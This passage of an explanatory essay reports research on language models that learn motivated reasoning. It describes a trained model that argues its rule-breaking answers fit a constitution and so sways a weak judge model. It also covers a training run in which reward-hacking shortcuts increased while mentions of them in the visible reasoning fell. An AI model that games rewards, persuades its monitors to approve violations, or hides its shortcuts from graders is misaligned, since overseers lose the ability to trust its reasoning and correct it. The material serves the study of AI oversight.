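Models argued for whichever behavior their training had rewarded. A model that had learned to play safe argued that a constitution calling for risk allowed it to play safe, and a model that had learned to take risks argued that a constitution calling for caution allowed it to take risks. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, gives a theoretical argument that rewards can encourage motivated reasoning even when nobody grades the reasoning.

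Language models don't seem to learn motivated reasoning just from training on human writing. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) repeated four political experiments with language models that had received no special training or assigned personality, and the models didn't reproduce the human pattern. In Howe and Carroll's experiment, by contrast, the motive came from the training.

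Howe and Carroll also tested whether the arguments would convince another judge. They asked an untrained copy of the same small model whether the final answer was consistent with the constitution, first without the reasoning and then with it. As training went on, there were more cases in which the judge identified the violation from the answer alone but approved the answer when the reasoning was included. With a more capable model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, as the judge, this happened in at most 2 of 60 cases, however long the training had lasted.

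So the small judge was weak, and in those cases it would have done better with less information. The manager's friend, too, would probably judge the split more accurately from the two work records alone than with her explanation added. Replacing every small judge with a larger one would be expensive, and Howe and Carroll point out that companies usually use smaller models to monitor larger ones. Passing only doubtful cases to the larger judge wouldn't solve this, because a small judge that has accepted the argument won't mark the case as doubtful.

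The experiment has limits. Howe and Carroll used one small model, ran each experiment once, and trained it entirely on examples that conflicted with the later rules, which no company is likely to do. They also usually asked the model for its preferred answer before it worked through the constitution. When they told it simply to follow the rules, it obeyed more often, though in most settings it still obeyed less as training went on. They used Gemini to rate how motivated the reasoning was, but one of them checked 50 of its ratings by hand, and 46 were within one point of the human rating on a five-point scale.

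### Pressure on the written reasoning

Howe and Carroll's model wrote arguments that openly favored breaking the rules, and its reward didn't depend on those arguments. Training can also put pressure on what a model writes in its reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about a small training run that did this and wasn't part of any released model.

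During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61 per cent less common in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions associated with reward hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the model mentioned them less often in the first run because the grader could see its reasoning.

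If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, it would have admitted 89 of them. If the number of shortcuts then rose by the same 26 per cent, it would have taken 126 at the end and admitted 80. Unadmitted shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46, while admitted ones would have fallen by only a tenth. Incriminating words fell by much more, 61 per cent, so either the remaining admissions became a good deal shorter or the two measures count different things.

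The judge's standard didn't change, but the model learned to withhold the evidence. Like the 500-euro gifts in Ockenfels and Werner's experiment, this hid something from a real spectator, which doesn't require self-deceit. The Google figures can't show whether the model also stopped representing its shortcuts as shortcuts or only stopped writing about them. Either way, its reasoning became less useful to anyone trying to detect the shortcuts.
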